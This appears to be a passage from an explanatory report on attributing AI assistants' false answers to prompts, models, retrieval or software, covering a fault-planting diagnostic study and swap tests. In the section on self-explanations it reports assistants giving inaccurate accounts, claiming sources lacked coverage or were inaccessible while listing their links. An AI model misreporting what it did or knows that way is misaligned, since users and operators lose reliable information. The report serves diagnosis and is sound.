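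About half of the cases always fall above the median. If every model became ten times less sensitive to its prompt, all the PS values and their median would shrink together, and LLaMA 2 would still count as highly sensitive. A model's label can also change because other models are added to the comparison. If the researchers had added two models with a PS of 0.10, the cut-off would have risen to 0.083 and Gwen's label would have changed from high to low. A fixed cut-off, such as a change in the error rate that would matter to users, would avoid both problems.

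The "unclassified" label is even more misleading. Suppose every model invents a birthday 99% of the time, however the user asks. Neither the prompt nor the choice of model makes a difference, so PS and MV are both zero and the errors count as noise, even though they are highly regular and have a cause that all the models share. The same would happen if every model read the same false page.

The scores also depend on which prompts the researchers chose to compare. One of their five kinds of prompt was deliberately vague or misleading, such as a question about the Swiss capital from a user who thinks it is Geneva. These prompts produced false answers 38.3% of the time, compared with 18.1% for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Leaving out the vague or misleading prompts would probably have lowered PS and made more of the error seem to come from the models.

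Three inconsistencies in the paper are also reasons for caution. The formula for MV gives one score per prompt, but the results give one per model. The paper includes error rates for GPT-4, then states that the researchers did not evaluate GPT-4. It also classifies DeepSeek's answer that Pluto is the largest planet as an error internal to the model. But DeepSeek answered correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and under the paper's own rule, an error that disappears with a better prompt is related to the prompt.

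### When two parts share the blame

Even perfect measurements can't always show what share of the false answers each part caused. Suppose the online shop tests two models with two system prompts, one neutral and one that tells the assistant to reassure customers. It counts how often each combination falsely promises a 60-day refund. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| Combination | Errors need both faults | Either fault is enough |
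|---|---|---|
| Model A, neutral prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Model A, reassuring prompt | 0% | 40% |
| Model B, neutral prompt | 0% | 40% |
| Model B, reassuring prompt | 40% | 40% |

In the middle column, the false promises occur only when model B is used with the reassuring prompt. Changing either the prompt or the model removes all of them, so each is responsible for 100% of the errors, and the shares add up to 200%. Starting from the safe combination and changing one thing at a time doesn't divide the responsibility either, because the errors appear only after the second change, and whichever part the shop changes second seems to cause them all. A split of 50% each would be a convention, and it would wrongly suggest that fixing the prompt removes only half of the errors.

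In the last column, if the shop uses model B with the reassuring prompt, it has to change both, because changing either one alone leaves the rate at 40%.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues propose a joint attribution score for interactions between prompts and models. For each combination, they multiply its difference from the model's average by its difference from the prompt's average. They average these products and divide by the standard deviations of the rates across prompts and across models. In the middle column, only the last combination contributes, with 20 × 20 = 400. The average over four combinations is 100, and dividing by 10 × 10 gives a score of 1. In the last column, only the first combination contributes, with −20 × −20 = 400, so the score is again 1. The two cases need opposite repairs but get the same score, so the shop would do better to look at the four error rates themselves.

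### Planting a fault to see who finds it

Engineers often diagnose an error by reading the record of what the assistant searched for and found. Leung and colleagues used this method to sort the errors of retrieval systems into 16 types, grouped by the stage where they arose: splitting the documents, searching, ranking the passages or writing the answer. In one case, the ranking program passed on irrelevant passages that mentioned New York, and the model answered that a company traded on the New York Stock Exchange. They attribute this error to the ranking, but the model would also have avoided it by answering that it couldn't tell.

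To test a method of diagnosis, researchers need errors whose origin they already know. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) describes creating such errors by planting faults in assistants that search in several steps. In one example, the assistant had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. It first found that Husodo was born in Indonesia, then that the other country was East Timor, and finally that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers went back to the second step, replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the retrieved text, and let the assistant continue from there. It then replied that the president's name was not provided.

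They then compared several methods of locating the fault, including these four:

- **Coverage** looks for the words of the right final answer in the text retrieved at each step, and picks the first step where too few of them appear.
- **An AI judge** reads the whole record and names the earliest step that went wrong.
- **Repairing one step** repeats the search at that step with clean documents, leaves the other steps as they were and asks for a new answer. It picks the first step whose repair corrects the answer.
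- **Repairing and rerunning** does the same, but lets the assistant redo everything after the repaired step.

All four methods were given the correct answer. The table gives the share of failures in which each method identified the exact step at fault. The obvious faults were empty or irrelevant search results and added claims that were false or outdated. The subtle faults changed a single fact in a relevant document.

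| Method | Obvious fault, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Subtle fault, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Repairing one step | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Repairing and rerunning | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Always picking step 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

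Coverage looks excellent when the fault is in the first step, but not when it is in a later one. A page about Husodo's birthplace has no reason to mention Guterres, so the first step lacks the words of the final answer even when nothing is wrong with it. Coverage picked step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures with obvious faults, and a program that always picked step 1 would have scored higher. If the researchers had planted faults only in the first step, they could have wrongly concluded that coverage was good at locating faults.

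The other methods did better at later steps, but still not well. For obvious faults, the judge was hardly better than picking one of the three steps at random, which would be right about a third of the time. For subtle faults at the second step, repairing one step scored 0.59 and the judge scored 0.49, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Repairing only the faulty step may not correct the answer, because the assistant chose its later searches using the bad information. Rerunning the later steps after a repair avoids this problem but can identify the wrong step as the cause. If the fault is at step 2 and the method repairs step 1 first, the assistant then repeats step 2 with clean documents. This removes the fault, so the method wrongly attributes it to step 1. This error probably explains much of the drop from 0.92 to 0.14.

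Searching the documents for a false statement also isn't enough to find its cause. Of the benchmark's 177 failures after a subtle fault, only 60 contained any of the planted words. In the other 117, the bad fact had led the assistant to give a different wrong answer or no answer. A shop that looks only for pages containing "60 days" could therefore miss the page that caused the error.

These numbers come from small samples of 21 to 91 failures each and from two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Pothuru and colleagues also didn't measure how often an assistant fails when they interrupt and resume it without planting a fault, so the planted faults may not have caused all the failures. They changed only the retrieved copy of a document, so the assistant could often find the truth in a later search. It still answered correctly after about 70% of the subtle faults at the first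 two steps. A shop's outdated page, by contrast, would stay in the collection and could mislead the assistant again.

A company can use the same idea to check its diagnostic tools. It could add a page with a distinctive false refund period, such as 47 days, to a test copy of its help pages and see whether the tools trace the resulting errors to that page. It should then repeat the test with faults in the search and the system prompt, because a tool that attributes every error to the documents would pass the first test.

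### An order of swap tests

The most direct evidence of what caused a particular false answer comes from changing one part of the assistant and asking the same question again. The shop can start with the easiest tests, and should undo each change before making the next.

| Test | If the false answer persists | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the question in new chats | Rules out a single unlucky choice of token | Suggests chance, a temporary software fault or something earlier in the original chat |
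| 2. Supply the right passage | Rules out a missing document or failed search as the whole explanation | Rules out an inability to read the passage, and points to the documents or the search |
| 3. Remove the system prompt | Rules out the prompt as a necessary cause | Shows that the prompt contributed |
| 4. Change the model | Rules out a fault peculiar to the first model as a necessary cause | Shows that the first model contributed, through its design or its training |
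| 5. Call the original model directly, with the same input | Rules out the app's routing and display as necessary causes | Points to the software or interface between the model and the user |

**Repeating the question** comes first because the other tests are hard to interpret without a starting rate. Even the best models are not fully consistent on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get such questions right every time. A false answer that appears in 5% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 60 attempts. After a change, a fall from 6 false answers in 20 attempts to 3 in 20 could easily be chance, but a fall from 12 to 3 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

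**Supplying the right passage** means pasting the current refund policy into the chat along with the question. If the answer becomes correct, the shop should check whether its collection already contained the policy. If so, the search probably missed it or ranked it too low; otherwise, the missing document explains the false answer. This test makes the model's task somewhat easier, because a passage that the user pastes in stands out more than one fragment among ten. For a stricter test, the shop can judge whether the fragments the search actually supplied were sufficient, as Joren and colleagues did.

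**Removing the system prompt** may also remove useful information, such as the name of the shop or the instruction to answer only from its help pages. Replacing the prompt with a short neutral one and then restoring the old lines one by one is safer. Stopping an error by removing a line is better evidence of its cause than stopping it by adding one, because an added line may only hide the error, as OpenAI's patch for GPT-4o did.

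**Changing the model** can't show whether the network's design or its training caused a false answer, since two models usually differ in both. If two models give the same false answer, the shop should suspect the text both received. But the models could still be at fault, because both may have learned to guess when they don't know an obscure fact.

**Calling the model directly** works only if the shop sends exactly the text and settings its software sent, which it can take from its logs. It should also compare the model's raw reply with what the customer saw, to check whether the chat window cut something off. If the direct call gives the same false answer, shared servers may still be at fault, as they were with Claude in 2025.

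When a change removes the error, the shop should reverse the change and check that the error comes back. The improvement may instead have come from an update that the model's developer made that day. The shop should also finish the other tests, since another change might work just as well and be easier to maintain.

If no single change corrects the answer, the shop has to change parts together, since two of them may each be causing the error. The passage, the prompt, the model and the route can each be old or new, which gives 16 combinations. Testing each combination 20 times produces 320 answers. A program can ask the questions, and a person can grade the answers in a few hours because only the number of days needs checking.

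### Asking the assistant why it was wrong

An assistant's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, because the same model generates it, yet many users ask for one instead of running these tests. The model can process the conversation again, but the conversation usually doesn't show which server handled the request, which passages the search discarded or how close the network came to choosing another token. The model can write a plausible account of any of these without access to that information.

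The EBU audit contains several false or doubtful accounts of this kind. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. Perplexity and ChatGPT sometimes claimed that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK hadn't covered a topic or that they couldn't access its content, and then listed links to NRK's own pages. The broadcasters had removed their technical blocks for the study, so a block is an unlikely reason. An assistant may have found the links without being able to open the pages, but nobody could confirm this from the answer.

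When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini wrongly answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

The AI judge in the experiment by Pothuru and colleagues had much better information than an assistant explaining itself in a chat. It received the right answer and the full record of the searches, but it still named the correct step in only 25% to 57% of cases, depending on the fault's type and location. These figures may not carry over exactly to an assistant explaining its own mistake, because the experiment tested how well the AI judged a record.

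An explanation can still suggest what to test. If the shop's assistant blames an old help page, the shop can look for the page, remove it and repeat the original question. The shop can also ask for the explanation in several copies of the same chat. If the assistant blames an old page in one copy and a misreading in another, the explanations are probably guesses.

### Tests that outsiders cannot run

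Anyone can repeat a question or paste in a passage, but the other tests usually require access that only the operator or developer has. An outsider can't remove a hidden system prompt or see the fragments the search supplied. Some apps let users choose a model, but the app may change its instructions or tools at the same time.

Outsiders can call the model directly when the developer sells access, but they may not know which model to call. Full Fact could not tell which versions people were using in the chatbots' apps, so it tested three Gemini models through Google's programming interface. For ChatGPT and Grok, it used the companies' interfaces without choosing a particular model.

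Even the shop can't test every possible cause. It can replace its supplier's model, but it can't retrain that model with cleaner data or with a reward for admitting doubt. Only the developer can do that, unless the model's weights are public and someone else has the money to train it further. Naboulsi could follow fabricated citations through post-training only because outsiders had access to the checkpoints.
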